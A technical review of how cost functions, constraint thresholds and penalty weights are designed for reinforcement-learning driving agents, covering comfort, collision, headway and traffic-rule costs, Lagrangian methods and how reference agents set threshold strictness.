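
### Per second or per kilometre?

A comfort measure that counts comfortable seconds gives a parked car a perfect score, which has distorted the well-known benchmark Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive runs driving programs through 220 short simulated routes, each built around a tricky situation. It splits every drive into one-second segments and reports the share that stay within nuPlan's comfort limits.

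*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) re-ran eight driving programs on all the routes and found that the comfort score correlated strongly with the time the car spent standing still (r = 0.97). This was partly due to faulty code. The benchmark compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates appear about 57 times too high, and it smoothed the signals too little, which exaggerates jerk. As a result, almost every segment in which the car moved counted as uncomfortable. Correcting the code still left a correlation of 0.66, because time spent stationary continued to count as comfortable.

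Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal segments and measured the share that the car drove comfortably. The correlation fell to 0.06. Of the eight programs, Orion rose from seventh place to first, while VAD fell from first to fifth. They point out that the lower correlation only confirms that the change did what it had to do. A better sign is that programs that drove fast relative to the surrounding traffic now tended to score lower on comfort, as one would expect (r = −0.69), though this result is based on only eight programs.

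A constraint can also be per kilometre. Suppose the agent may have at most κ units of cost per metre. The condition "total cost ≤ κ × total distance" is the same as

total of (cost in this step − κ × metres covered in this step) ≤ 0,

so the designer can use the bracket as the cost function, without discounting, and set the threshold to zero. Standing still then adds nothing and earns nothing. The cost can be negative while the car moves, which would normally reward a longer drive, but on a fixed route the distance is fixed too. The parked car still meets this constraint, with zero on both sides, so it remains the objective's job to get the car moving.

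The counts also depend on step length. At twenty steps a second instead of ten, the braking counts for the two stops double to 50 and 110, so a threshold chosen for the old counts becomes twice as strict. Multiplying every cost by Δt avoids this by converting the counts to seconds. This gives 2.5 and 5.5 seconds at any step length.

Jerk is also sensitive to Δt because calculating it requires dividing by Δt. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive assumed ten steps a second for recordings that had twenty, and they say this doubled the measured jerk. But dividing a change by twice the true step length should halve the result. Either way, a factor-of-two error is enough to determine whether the gentle stop passes.

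### Collisions and leaving the road

The most direct safety cost is an indicator that equals 1 when the vehicle hits something. Zhang and colleagues also set it to 1 when the vehicle leaves the road, and Lin and colleagues do the same when it breaks a traffic rule. Combining these events is harmless if the threshold is exactly zero. With any higher threshold, the agent could crash instead of brushing the kerb or running a red light, because the cost is the same.

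Designers also have to decide what counts as one collision. If the cost is 1 for each time step of contact, at 10 steps per second, a car that scrapes along a barrier for a second has a cost of 10, while a car that hits a pedestrian and bounces off may have a cost of 1. nuPlan counts a collision once, however long it lasts, and only if the car should have prevented it. Hitting a stationary object counts, for instance, but being struck from behind doesn't. One at-fault collision with a traffic cone halves the score for the drive, and any with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist reduces it to zero.

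A magnitude cost can represent severity. One formula in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues is

penalty = x × (speed² + 0.5),

where x is a constant. With speeds in m/s, a crash at 15 m/s costs about nine times as much as one at 5 m/s, in line with the energy involved. The 0.5 ensures that even a very slow collision costs something. A threshold on the total would treat nine slow crashes about the same as one fast one.

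nuPlan checks whether the car has left the road by testing whether any corner is more than 0.3 metres outside the drivable area. The tolerance allows for the box drawn around the car being a little too large. Canevaro and colleagues raised it to 3 metres for streets where drivers often negotiate shared space. That seems very generous, as most cars are less than 2 metres wide.

At racing speeds the car may leave the road because its tyres lose their grip. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the yaw rate to μg / speed, where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. The cost starts to rise before the car reaches this limit if the remaining margin is shrinking too fast relative to its size. A second cost does the same for sideslip, the angle between where the car points and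 where it travels.

With μ = 1, the limit corresponds to a lateral acceleration of 9.8 m/s², twice nuPlan's comfort limit. On the track where it trained, the constrained agent broke the yaw limit nearly as often as an agent without constraints (17.4 against 18.7 on a time-adjusted count). It broke the sideslip limit much less often (5.1 against 9.0) and was faster. But it also had a racing line to guide it, so these improvements can't be attributed to the costs alone.

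### Headway, time to collision and safe distance

Several costs rise before anything has gone wrong. Headway is the time the car would take to reach the current position of the vehicle in front:

headway = gap / own speed.

At 15 m/s, a gap of 30 metres is a headway of 2 seconds. Selvaraj and colleagues associate aggressive drivers with headways of 1 second or less, normal drivers with about 1.5 and cautious drivers with 1.8 or more. They use an indicator cost to enforce a minimum. (Their formula, as printed, charges for headways *above* the minimum, which must be another reversed sign.)

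Time to collision takes the other vehicle's speed into account. When one car follows another, it is

time to collision = gap / (own speed − speed of the vehicle in front),

and it is infinite if the gap isn't closing. For general traffic, nuPlan moves every vehicle forward at its present speed and heading in steps of 0.1 seconds, up to 3 seconds ahead, and records when the outlines first overlap. A drive fails if the time ever drops to 0.95 seconds or below. As a magnitude cost, the inverse of the time to collision is a common choice, because it rises steeply as the crash gets closer.

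Abouelazm and colleagues cite researchers who prefer time to collision to headway, because a short time to collision nearly always calls for immediate action, whereas a short headway may be harmless. Time to collision is useful for detecting emergencies, but it doesn't account for what could happen next. A car following 6 metres behind another, both at 15 m/s, has an infinite time to collision, but if the car in front brakes hard, the following driver has almost no time to respond.

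Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, addresses this by assuming a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating for a response time ρ before it notices, and then brakes at a moderate rate. The minimum safe distance is the gap at which the two still don't touch:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

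or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front car, a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time, b_min is the braking it can be relied on to manage afterwards, and b_max is the hardest braking of the front car. The first two terms are the distance covered while responding, the next is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. An indicator cost is 1 whenever the gap is below d_min, and a magnitude cost is the shortfall in metres.

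Take ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², with both cars at 15 m/s. Then

d_min = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres,

a headway of 1.7 seconds. The three measures disagree in instructive ways:

| Situation, own speed 15 m/s | Headway | Time to collision | Minimum safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m behind a car at the same speed | 0.4 s | infinite | 25.7 m, so 19.7 m short |
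| 33 m behind a stationary car | 2.2 s | 2.2 s | 39.8 m, so 6.8 m short |

Time to collision does not capture the danger of following another car at 6 metres. A driver approaching a stationary car can satisfy both a two-second headway rule and nuPlan's 0.95-second time-to-collision limit, yet still have to brake at 4.4 m/s² or more to stop in time after a half-second response.

The safe distance depends heavily on its assumptions. If the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance falls from 25.7 metres to 11.6. The designer still has to use judgement, but about quantities that engineers can measure and argue about. As of 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning study that had built the model into its reward.

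### Counting crashes or counting warnings

The main argument for early-warning costs is that crashes are rare. Suppose a policy crashes once in 1,000 drives, and training measures the cost over batches of 100. About nine batches in ten contain no crash, so their measured cost is zero and the Lagrange multiplier falls, as if the agent were perfectly safe. When a batch contains a crash, the measured rate is at least ten times the true rate. It takes roughly 3,000 drives in a row without a crash to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Short headways occur often, so a few drives are enough to estimate their frequency.

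Penalizing early warning signs, such as a short headway, also gives the agent feedback sooner. At ten steps a second with a discount factor of 0.95, a crash three seconds ahead has only about a fifth of its weight now, while the cost of a short headway applies immediately. If only collisions have a cost, a near miss costs the same as passing at a safe distance. Agents that learn from recorded drives may never see a crash, but every recording contains gaps and speeds.

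The argument against using warnings such as a short time to collision as costs is that they can occur without a crash, and crashes can occur without them. In the recordings that Canevaro and colleagues used, human drivers fell below the limit on time to collision in about 9% of scenarios, even with the limit lowered to 0.5 seconds. None of the drivers caused a collision, partly because scenarios with at-fault collisions had already been filtered out.

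Of the five driving programs in the same test, the one that did worst on the time-to-collision check also did worst at avoiding at-fault collisions, but the check was little use for ranking the other four. The worst program passed the check in 74% of scenarios and avoided at-fault collisions in 79%. The other four passed in 78% to 81% and avoided at-fault collisions in 86% to 89%, and the one that passed most often didn't have the fewest collisions.

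Comfort costs can also work against safety, because sometimes the right response is to brake hard. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that Bench2Drive's edge cases often call for the sharp manoeuvres that its comfort limits penalise, since those limits come from ordinary driving. Across twenty published methods, those that drove better had lower comfort scores (r = −0.73). The stationary-car problem explains at least part of this correlation. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues used their corrected measure and compared methods at equal speed, they found no sign of a conflict between comfort and driving well.

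Abouelazm and colleagues recommend using both a collision penalty and a continuous risk penalty. Writing these as constraints has the advantage of giving each its own threshold, so the designer can allow short headways in 2% of steps without deciding how many short headways are as bad as one crash.

Penalizing predicted collisions is a possible compromise between penalizing short headway and penalizing actual collisions. *QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner, not a reinforcement learning agent, that estimates how likely each spot on the road is to be occupied over the next five seconds. A planned path costs more the likelier it is to hit something, and sooner collisions cost more than later ones. The planner adds separate costs for passing close in front, behind or to the side, and the front and rear costs fall linearly with distance. Predicted collisions are more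 closely tied to actual collisions than headway is, but the cost's accuracy depends on the predictions.

### Speed limits, lanes and direction

Traffic law looks easier to write as costs, because it already comes with numbers. For speeding, nuPlan uses a magnitude. It adds up the excess speed over time and computes

score = 1 − (summed excess) / (2.23 m/s × length of the drive),

with a minimum of zero. The 2.23 m/s is about 5 miles per hour. In a 15-second drive, going 1 m/s over the limit throughout gives a score of 0.55. So does going 15 m/s over for a single second, which any traffic court would treat very differently. Squaring the excess, or adding an indicator for extreme speeding, would separate the two.

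For driving on the wrong side, nuPlan measures how far the car moves against the direction of traffic within one second. Up to 2 metres is acceptable, more than 6 metres scores zero, and anything in between scores half. For lane keeping, NAVSIM penalises a car only if it stays too far from the centre line for an extended time, so a brief swerve around a pothole isn't penalised, as it would be under the racing study's cost on distance at every step. NAVSIM switches this check off at intersections, where the map's centre lines often don't match the road markings. For traffic lights, the usual measure is the rate of red-light violations.

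Lawful driving is hard to write as a cost because traffic rules have exceptions. A driver who finds a van parked in the lane will usually cross into the opposite lane to get round it, and most people would think that better than waiting behind it. Canevaro and colleagues raised nuPlan's limits on wrong-way driving to 4 and 10 metres partly for this reason. Even so, most of the programs they tested failed to overtake parked vehicles through the opposite lane. A looser limit permits the manoeuvre, but it also permits drifting into oncoming traffic for no reason. To distinguish the two, the cost function has to include the parked van and the oncoming cars as well as the position of the lane.

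## Why set thresholds instead of penalty weights when requirements conflict?

A car that has to get round a parked van may brake hard, squeeze past or cross the centre line. Even after defining a cost for each of these, the designer has to decide how much of one to accept to avoid another, and how much delay to accept to avoid all three. A penalty weight sets how many metres of progress offset one hard stop, whereas a threshold limits how often hard stops may happen.

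A limit on how often something happens is easier to choose than a penalty weight. A designer can look up how often good drivers brake hard, and can explain "one hard stop per 50 kilometres" to a passenger or a regulator. To set a weight, the designer has to decide how many metres of progress to give up to avoid one hard stop, and hardly anyone has a considered view on whether that should be 40 or 400.

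OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated robot tasks, argues for thresholds using the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful driving completes 20 trips a day with 0.1 collisions, and reckless driving completes 30 trips with 0.5. Reckless driving adds 10 trips and 0.4 collisions, so it earns more whenever the fine is less than 25 times the fare. A fine of 200 deters it at a fare of 6 but not at 10. Any fixed pair of rewards and penalties implies a break-even crash rate, whether or not the designer calculates it. If the designer instead sets a threshold of 0.1 collisions a day, a higher fare makes no difference, because training raises the fine until the car meets the limit.

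With a threshold, the agent also has no reason to keep improving on a requirement it already meets. If hard stops carry a fixed penalty weight instead, the agent may keep giving up speed to make them far rarer than anyone asked for. An agent with a threshold can go faster, even if that causes more hard stops, as long as it stays within the limit.

### Searching for weights by hand

The best evidence on how hard it is to find good penalty weights comes from video games, not driving. Roy and colleagues trained a character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They tried seven weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for 3 million steps on each combination.

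With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied, and many also reached the goal efficiently. Adding a requirement about lava, which often lies in the way, raised the number of runs to 49. Only two of those produced an agent that met both requirements and did well at the task. One used weights of 0.1 and 2, the other 0.25 and 1. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs succeeded.

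The number of runs would grow from 7 to 343 in any problem, but the success rate depends on the task. In the racing study, about a tenth of the fixed weight pairs met both thresholds. Some of the 343 agents might have succeeded with more training, since Roy and colleagues later gave their constrained agents 10 million steps on a harder version with five requirements. Still, the search used about a billion steps in total and found nothing usable.

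### Meeting five requirements at once

The harder version added limits on speed and jumping. A plain Lagrangian agent could meet any one of the five requirements and still reach the goal. When given all five together, it met them but failed the task entirely. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that broke no rules, like a car that learns to stay parked. Roy and colleagues changed the method in two ways to address this.

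The first change keeps the multipliers from growing without limit. Each constraint k has an underlying number z_k, which rises while the agent violates the constraint, and the objective has its own number a₀. The multiplier is

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

and the objective gets whatever is left, so the weights always add up to 1. To test this, Roy and colleagues set an impossible requirement, that the character never touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, and then replaced it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers the penalty kept climbing, the agent's predictions of future costs diverged and its performance collapsed. With normalised multipliers, training stayed stable.

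But normalising makes the parked-car problem worse. If a₀ is 0 and two violated constraints have reached z = 3, each constraint has a weight of about 0.49 and the objective has a weight of only 0.02. The agent then has almost no reason to work on the task until it satisfies both constraints.

The second change therefore also makes success a constraint, requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short of that rate, the multiplier on success rises, and whenever it exceeds the main reward's own weight, training uses it to weight the main reward instead. In the example, if success has also reached z = 3, the main reward's weight goes from about 0.02 to 0.33. The main reward is more useful than the success signal because it also rewards progress toward the goal.

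With the success constraint alone, agents met all five requirements and reached the goal. Applying its multiplier to the main reward made them learn much faster. The method also worked with four behavioural requirements on a much larger map with buildings and uneven ground, although training there took up to 50 million steps. For driving, the equivalent of the success constraint would be a minimum rate of completed trips. The designer would have to choose this number too, but it is easy to understand.

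### When weights and thresholds give the same policy

A sceptic could reply that a threshold is only a roundabout way of choosing a weight. Le and colleagues prove something close to this. They compare two problems, in which C is the main cost, G the cumulative constraint cost and τ the threshold:

- minimise C(π) + λG(π)
- minimise C(π) subject to G(π) ≤ τ

Under three conditions, every positive weight λ gives the same optimal solutions as some threshold τ, and every threshold gives the same optimal solutions as some weight.

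To convert a weight into a threshold, we find the best policy for that weight and use its constraint cost as the threshold. That policy is also the best one under the threshold, because any policy that met the threshold with a lower main cost would also have a lower weighted total, so the first policy would not have been best for that weight. The conditions matter when converting thresholds to weights.

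The set of policies must be convex, which here means that the agent may choose between policies at random. In the earlier example, the brisk style makes 100 units of progress at a braking cost of 3.2, and the gentle style makes 88 units at 0.8. Suppose a medium style makes 90 units at a cost of 2. If the agent can't choose at random, the medium style is the best way to meet a threshold of 2, but no penalty weight makes it the best choice. It beats the brisk style only if the weight is above 8.3, and the gentle style only if the weight is below 1.7. If the agent can choose at random, an equal mix of brisk and gentle is better than the medium style, because it averages 94 units at the same cost of 2.

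Some policy must also be able to stay strictly below the threshold. Suppose a designer sets the braking threshold at the lowest level any policy can reach, and the first bit of braking above that level gains a disproportionate amount of progress. Every finite penalty weight may then leave the agent slightly over the limit. Le and colleagues suggest raising such a threshold slightly.

Finally, the threshold must bind, since otherwise the matching weight is zero.

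If these conditions hold, weights can produce any good behaviour that thresholds can. But a designer who sets a weight instead of a threshold has to find the weight that meets the requirement, sometimes more than once. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the right weight depends on how the environment responds to the agent. Moving a car from quiet roads to busy ones may therefore call for a new weight for the same requirement, while the threshold can stay the same.

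The proof shows that the best constrained policy is among the best policies for the matching weight, but other policies may tie with it. At a weight of 5, the brisk style ties with the coin toss but breaks the threshold. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only equal play is safe if the opponent starts to adapt.

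Calvo-Fullana and colleagues built an example in which this tie alone causes the failure. An agent moves between a hub and two regions. From the hub it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the hub. Choosing between the two available moves by coin toss at every step achieves this exactly.

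With fixed rewards, the agent would earn 1 point per step at the hub and w points per step in either region. If w is below 1, the agent shuttles between the hub and the regions and spends half its time at the hub, which leaves too little for the regions. If w is above 1, it enters one region and never leaves. If w is exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the rewards don't favor the right one. Giving the regions different rewards only makes the agent neglect one of them. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states more generally that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express every goal in a class that includes constrained problems.

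Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the policy the current multipliers as an extra input and continuing to update them after training, while the agent acts. They prove that over a long enough run the agent meets every requirement with probability 1, and that its main reward comes within a margin of the optimum that shrinks with the step size. A car with the two driving styles would start briskly, build up a penalty as it brakes, drive gently until the penalty falls, and then speed up again. A single long drive would meet the braking limit, whereas choosing a style by coin toss before each drive leaves every brisk drive over it. The guarantee gives little assurance about a ten-minute trip, and passengers might find the changes of style strange.

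### Thresholds in a driving model

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared weights and thresholds on driving itself in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They started with Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text and produces text. They first trained it to write out a car's path for the next four seconds by imitating recorded drives, including about 92,000 scenes from NAVSIM. They then continued training with reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes.

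The learning method extends group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each scene, the model generates 16 paths, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Using the group's average avoids the second network that many methods need to predict future rewards.

The model had to meet three requirements in 99% of cases: avoid causing collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction. Girgis and colleagues left out traffic lights because the model almost always obeyed them already. The objective was NAVSIM's weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two comfort measures, so thresholds replaced only some of the weights. Progress still counted two and a half times as much as each comfort measure because NAVSIM's designers had chosen those weights.

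The tests used 450 difficult real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones in which the car often begins off course. NAVSIM's overall score for a scene is the weighted average, or zero if the car fails any of the three requirements or runs a red light. A violation doesn't count if the human driver in the recording committed the same one.

The main comparison was with fixed weights. One set weighted the three requirements and the objective equally. Another was based on the starting model's weaknesses and gave 0.8 to the drivable area, 0.1 to collisions and 0.05 each to direction and the objective. Girgis and colleagues also trained models directly on the overall score and tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that does use a second network. In the table, "combined first" and "normalised first" are two ways of merging the rewards, which the next part explains. The first four columns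 of numbers are for the real scenes.

| Training | No collision | Drivable area | Direction | Progress | Score, real | Score, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Overall score as reward, GRPO | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Overall score as reward, PPO | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.945 | 0.862 | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| Equal weights, combined first | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.876 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
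| Equal weights, normalised first | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Informed weights, combined first | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Informed weights, normalised first | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Thresholds, PPO | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.994 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Thresholds, GRPO, combined first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.987 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
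| Thresholds, GRPO, normalised first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Every model trained with fixed weights scored lower than the starting model. These models made more progress but left the road more often. On the real scenes, all three models trained with thresholds improved on the starting model. Training on the overall score also did badly, probably because one violation reduces it to zero. A path that clips the kerb and one that also hits a cyclist both score zero, so the model can't learn which is closer to acceptable.

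No model reached the 99% target on all three requirements. The model with the best score on real scenes had rates equivalent to roughly 19 collisions, 32 departures from the drivable area and 5 cases of driving the wrong way in 450 scenes, while 99% would allow four or five of each. On the synthetic scenes, its rates fell to 0.853 for avoiding collisions, 0.830 for staying in the drivable area and 0.897 for driving in the right direction.

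PPO with thresholds had fewer collisions in both sets of scenes and the best score of any trained model on the synthetic scenes. The results are therefore stronger evidence for thresholds than for GRPO, whose main advantage over PPO here is that it doesn't need a second 3-billion-parameter network. A rule-based planner with privileged information about each scene beat every trained model, scoring 0.834 and 0.687.

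Girgis and colleagues report only two sets of weights and did not search for good ones, which weakens the case against weights. The equivalence result gives some reason to think better weights exist. But finding the right final weights may not be enough. In the best threshold run, the emphasis shifted from the drivable area to collisions, which no fixed set of weights can do.

### Why the order of normalising matters

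GRPO normalises each path's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. With several costs, a programmer can combine them and then normalise the total, or normalise each one and then combine them. Combining first is common, but it interferes with the multipliers.

When none of the 16 paths in a group breaks a rule, they differ only in their objective scores. If training has cut the objective's weight to 0.05 to prioritize staying on the road, each score is multiplied by 0.05. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by it cancels the weight, and the model gets the same push towards progress as it would with a weight of 1.

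More generally, Girgis and colleagues show that combining first gives each normalised cost an effective weight of

λ_k × σ_k / σ_S,

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. Since σ_S depends on every multiplier and on how the 16 paths happened to turn out, raising one multiplier also changes the effective weight of everything else. Normalising first keeps the weight at λ_k.

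The training results match this. When scores were combined before being normalised, the drivable-area multiplier rose nearly to its maximum and the objective's weight fell almost to zero, but progress kept improving and the drivable-area rate stayed below 99%. When scores were normalised first, that rate improved within about 1,000 steps while progress fell. After about 2,500 steps, collisions became more common, and their multiplier rose sharply in response.

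Girgis and colleagues saw a related effect in a small grid game, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava or letting its battery run low. Each violation had a threshold of 1%. Combining before normalising pushed both violation rates almost to zero and held them there, leaving most of the allowance unused. When normalising came first, the rates rose towards 1% and training was more consistent across five runs.

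Normalising first introduces its own distortion. If one path in 16 leaves the road, its cost is nearly four standard deviations above the average, but if half of them do, the cost of each is only one above. This gives rare violations extra emphasis. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly. The multipliers still respond to the actual violation rates, so the definition of compliance doesn't change.

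### Lane keeping with learned weights

In *CRLLK*, Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a small robot car that follows a lane using a camera. The objective was distance travelled, and two thresholds limited the average distance from the lane centre to 5 centimetres and the collision cost to 0.02 per drive.

They trained one agent with a fixed list of actions and one with continuous control, and compared each with PPO on a fixed reward:

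| Agent | Distance from lane centre | Collision cost per drive | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, fixed actions | 6.6 cm | 0.17 | 69.0 |
| Fixed reward, fixed actions | 9.9 cm | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| Thresholds, continuous control | 3.1 cm | 0.05 | 62.4 |
| Fixed reward, continuous control | 10.4 cm | 0.34 | 51.3 |

The agents with thresholds did better on all three measures, but neither met the collision threshold: one was at more than eight times the limit and the other at two and a half times. Only the agent with continuous control met the lane threshold. The averages cover just two training runs, and the gain in distance for continuous control is well within the spread. Gao and colleagues also used a single fixed reward in this comparison, so the results don't show that thresholds beat well-chosen weights.

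With a lane threshold of 5 centimetres, the agent stayed closer to the centre than with 7.5, but it covered less distance and turned left and right more often. Since steering had no cost, the tighter limit may well have made the ride less smooth. The trained policy also drove a real robot car on three small courses, and a video shows the results.

### Ranking the requirements instead

A designer might avoid both prices and frequencies by saying only which requirements matter most. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, did this for a racing car with seven requirements:

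1. complete a lap within a time limit
2. never hit the walls
3. stay near the centre of the track
4. keep above a minimum speed
5. keep below a maximum speed
6. steer at comfortable angles
7. send smooth commands to the motor and steering

Avoiding the walls is a safety requirement and comes first. Completing the lap is the target and comes second. The other five requirements count as comfort and come last, with no order among them.

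Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 or 0, depending on whether the car is clear of the walls, and the rest vary continuously. The value of a situation is then

Ψ = safety + safety × lap progress + safety × lap progress × (sum of the five comfort scores).

When the car is halfway round the track and its comfort scores add up to 4, Ψ is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If the car hits a wall, Ψ drops to 0 however smoothly it was driving. At each step the agent's reward is the change in Ψ, plus 1 if it has completed the lap.

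Under this design, the comfort terms help the agent learn but, in theory, don't change what it should finally do. The changes in Ψ over a drive add up to its final value minus its initial value, so jerky steering in the middle of a lap doesn't lower the total if the car is smooth at the end. Berducci and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the best policy is also best under the lap reward alone. Comfort did count a little in the experiments, because training used a discount factor of 0.99, which leaves about 1% of Ψ as a real reward at each step.

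On the racing task, ranking did about as well as ordinary weighted sums. The ranked agent completed a lap without a collision in 73% of tests, against 69% with equal weights and 75% with weights that decreased from safety to comfort. Ranking did better when the car had to follow another one, with 99% against 73% for equal weights and 81% for decreasing weights. On the hardest task, a two-legged robot crossing rough ground, ranking succeeded in 85% of tests and the weighted sums in 3%. Ranking therefore seems to be a good way to avoid choosing bad weights, at least on harder tasks. The policies also ran on physical model racing cars.

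A ranking of requirements doesn't specify how often each one must be met. Adding the comfort requirements raised the share of time with smooth commands from 32% to 70% and with comfortable steering from 8% to 27%, but cut the share of time above the minimum speed from 89% to 48%. If a passenger needs comfortable steering 95% of the time, the ranking has no way to set that target.

### When the thresholds cannot all be met

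A set of thresholds can be infeasible even if each one is reasonable on its own. Suppose that in dense traffic, the share of steps with braking and the share with a short headway always add up to at least 10%. An agent could limit braking to 5% of steps or short headways to 2%, but not both.

As with a single infeasible threshold, ordinary multipliers then keep growing until the objective has almost no influence. If one point less braking always means one point more short headways, the agent works on whichever cost has the larger multiplier. This keeps the two multipliers close together, which requires both rates to exceed their limits by the same amount on average. The agent ends up with 6.5% braking and 3.5% short headways, which is 30% over one limit and 75% over the other. Nobody chose that compromise, and it depends on the multipliers' step sizes. If the braking multiplier had twice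 the step size of the other, the result would be 6% and 4%.

Normalised multipliers prevent the collapse that Roy and colleagues saw, but they can't make the thresholds feasible. Girgis and colleagues warn that one infeasible constraint can stop progress on the others, and they have no general method for choosing thresholds that avoid this. They suggest starting with loose thresholds and tightening them during training.

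When they applied their method to school mathematics questions, they set lower thresholds for smaller models because a threshold that was too high for a model could be infeasible. They required 75% correct answers from the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 90% from the one with 3 billion and 95% from the one with 7 billion. All three met their thresholds on the training questions but scored 71%, 80% and 89% on the test questions, so a model can still miss a threshold on new cases even if it met that threshold in training.

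A designer can check a single threshold by training an agent to minimise only that cost. If even this agent exceeds the limit, the threshold is probably too strict. The check misses conflicts like the one between braking and headway, where an agent can meet each limit separately but not both together. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also cites a proof that checking whether a whole set of thresholds can be met together is NP-hard when the costs have different discount factors, as they might if a designer looked a few seconds ahead for comfort and much further for collisions.

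Berducci and colleagues give an example from their own list of requirements. A car that always keeps above a minimum speed and never steers beyond a comfortable angle can't get round a sufficiently sharp bend, so it hits the wall. If each requirement becomes a constraint with a threshold of zero, no policy can satisfy them all on such a track, and the Lagrangian method doesn't specify which to give up. A designer could rank the thresholds in advance, then loosen the limits on speed and steering until some policy can avoid the wall.

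## How does the choice of reference agent decide how strict a threshold is?

Designers can lower the risk of choosing an impossible threshold by starting from what an existing agent does. They train a reference agent on the objective alone, measure its cumulative cost, and allow the new agent a fixed fraction α of it:

d = α × J_C(reference).

Le and colleagues set α to 0.75 for their simulated racing car. A figure like 75% is little guide to how strict the threshold is unless you know how the reference agent drives.

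### One percentage, four thresholds

Suppose a car must brake at least 10 times to complete a certain track. If the reference agent brakes 40 times, a 75% threshold allows 30, which is 20 more than the minimum. If the reference agent brakes 12 times, the same 75% threshold allows only 9, which no policy can meet.

Call the lowest possible cost of finishing the drive m. Only the cost above m is avoidable, so the strictness of the threshold depends on how much of that part the new agent has to remove:

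share to remove = (1 − α) × J_C(reference) / (J_C(reference) − m).

| Reference brakes | Threshold at 75% | Avoidable braking | Share to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 30 | 30 | 33% |
| 20 times | 15 | 10 | 50% |
| 14 times | 10.5 | 4 | 88% |
| 12 times | 9 | 2 | 150%, which is impossible |

The rule is most lenient when the reference drives badly. An agent held to 75% of the worst reference's cost can pass while braking three times as often as the track requires. The threshold is feasible only if the reference's cost is at least m/α, or about 13.3 here. Improving the reference therefore tightens the threshold even if the percentage stays the same, and may make it impossible for any policy to meet.

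The difficulty disappears when m is zero, because the share to remove is 1 − α for any reference agent. A percentage is therefore easier to interpret for collisions, which a good driver can nearly always avoid, than for braking, which every driver has to do.

For braking, the designer could apply the fraction to the avoidable part only:

d = m + α × (J_C(reference) − m).

This gives a threshold of 32.5 for the reference agent that brakes 40 times and 11.5 for the one that brakes 12 times, and both are feasible. To estimate m, the designer can train an agent to brake as little as possible while still finishing the drive. If it didn't have to finish, the agent would avoid braking by staying parked.

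### What changes the reference's cost

The more the reference agent's reward favours speed, the more rough driving the designer ends up allowing. In the racing game, a larger penalty for slowness would probably have produced a faster reference agent that braked more often, so a limit set at 75% of its braking would have been looser.

The reference agent's training time also affects how strict the threshold is, but the direction is hard to predict. A half-trained agent might constantly brake sharply, or it might hardly move. It might also leave the road after five seconds, and its total cost would then be low because the drive was short. Measuring the cost per kilometre would correct for that.

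Two runs of the same training program can also produce quite different drivers, because the random seed determines the network's starting weights and the chance events during training. Spoor and colleagues trained ten agents with the same fixed penalty weight on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. Anyone who picked one of those runs as the reference would be choosing the threshold almost at random. These agents were penalized for speeding, and unconstrained ones may vary less, but basing the reference on a single run is still risky.

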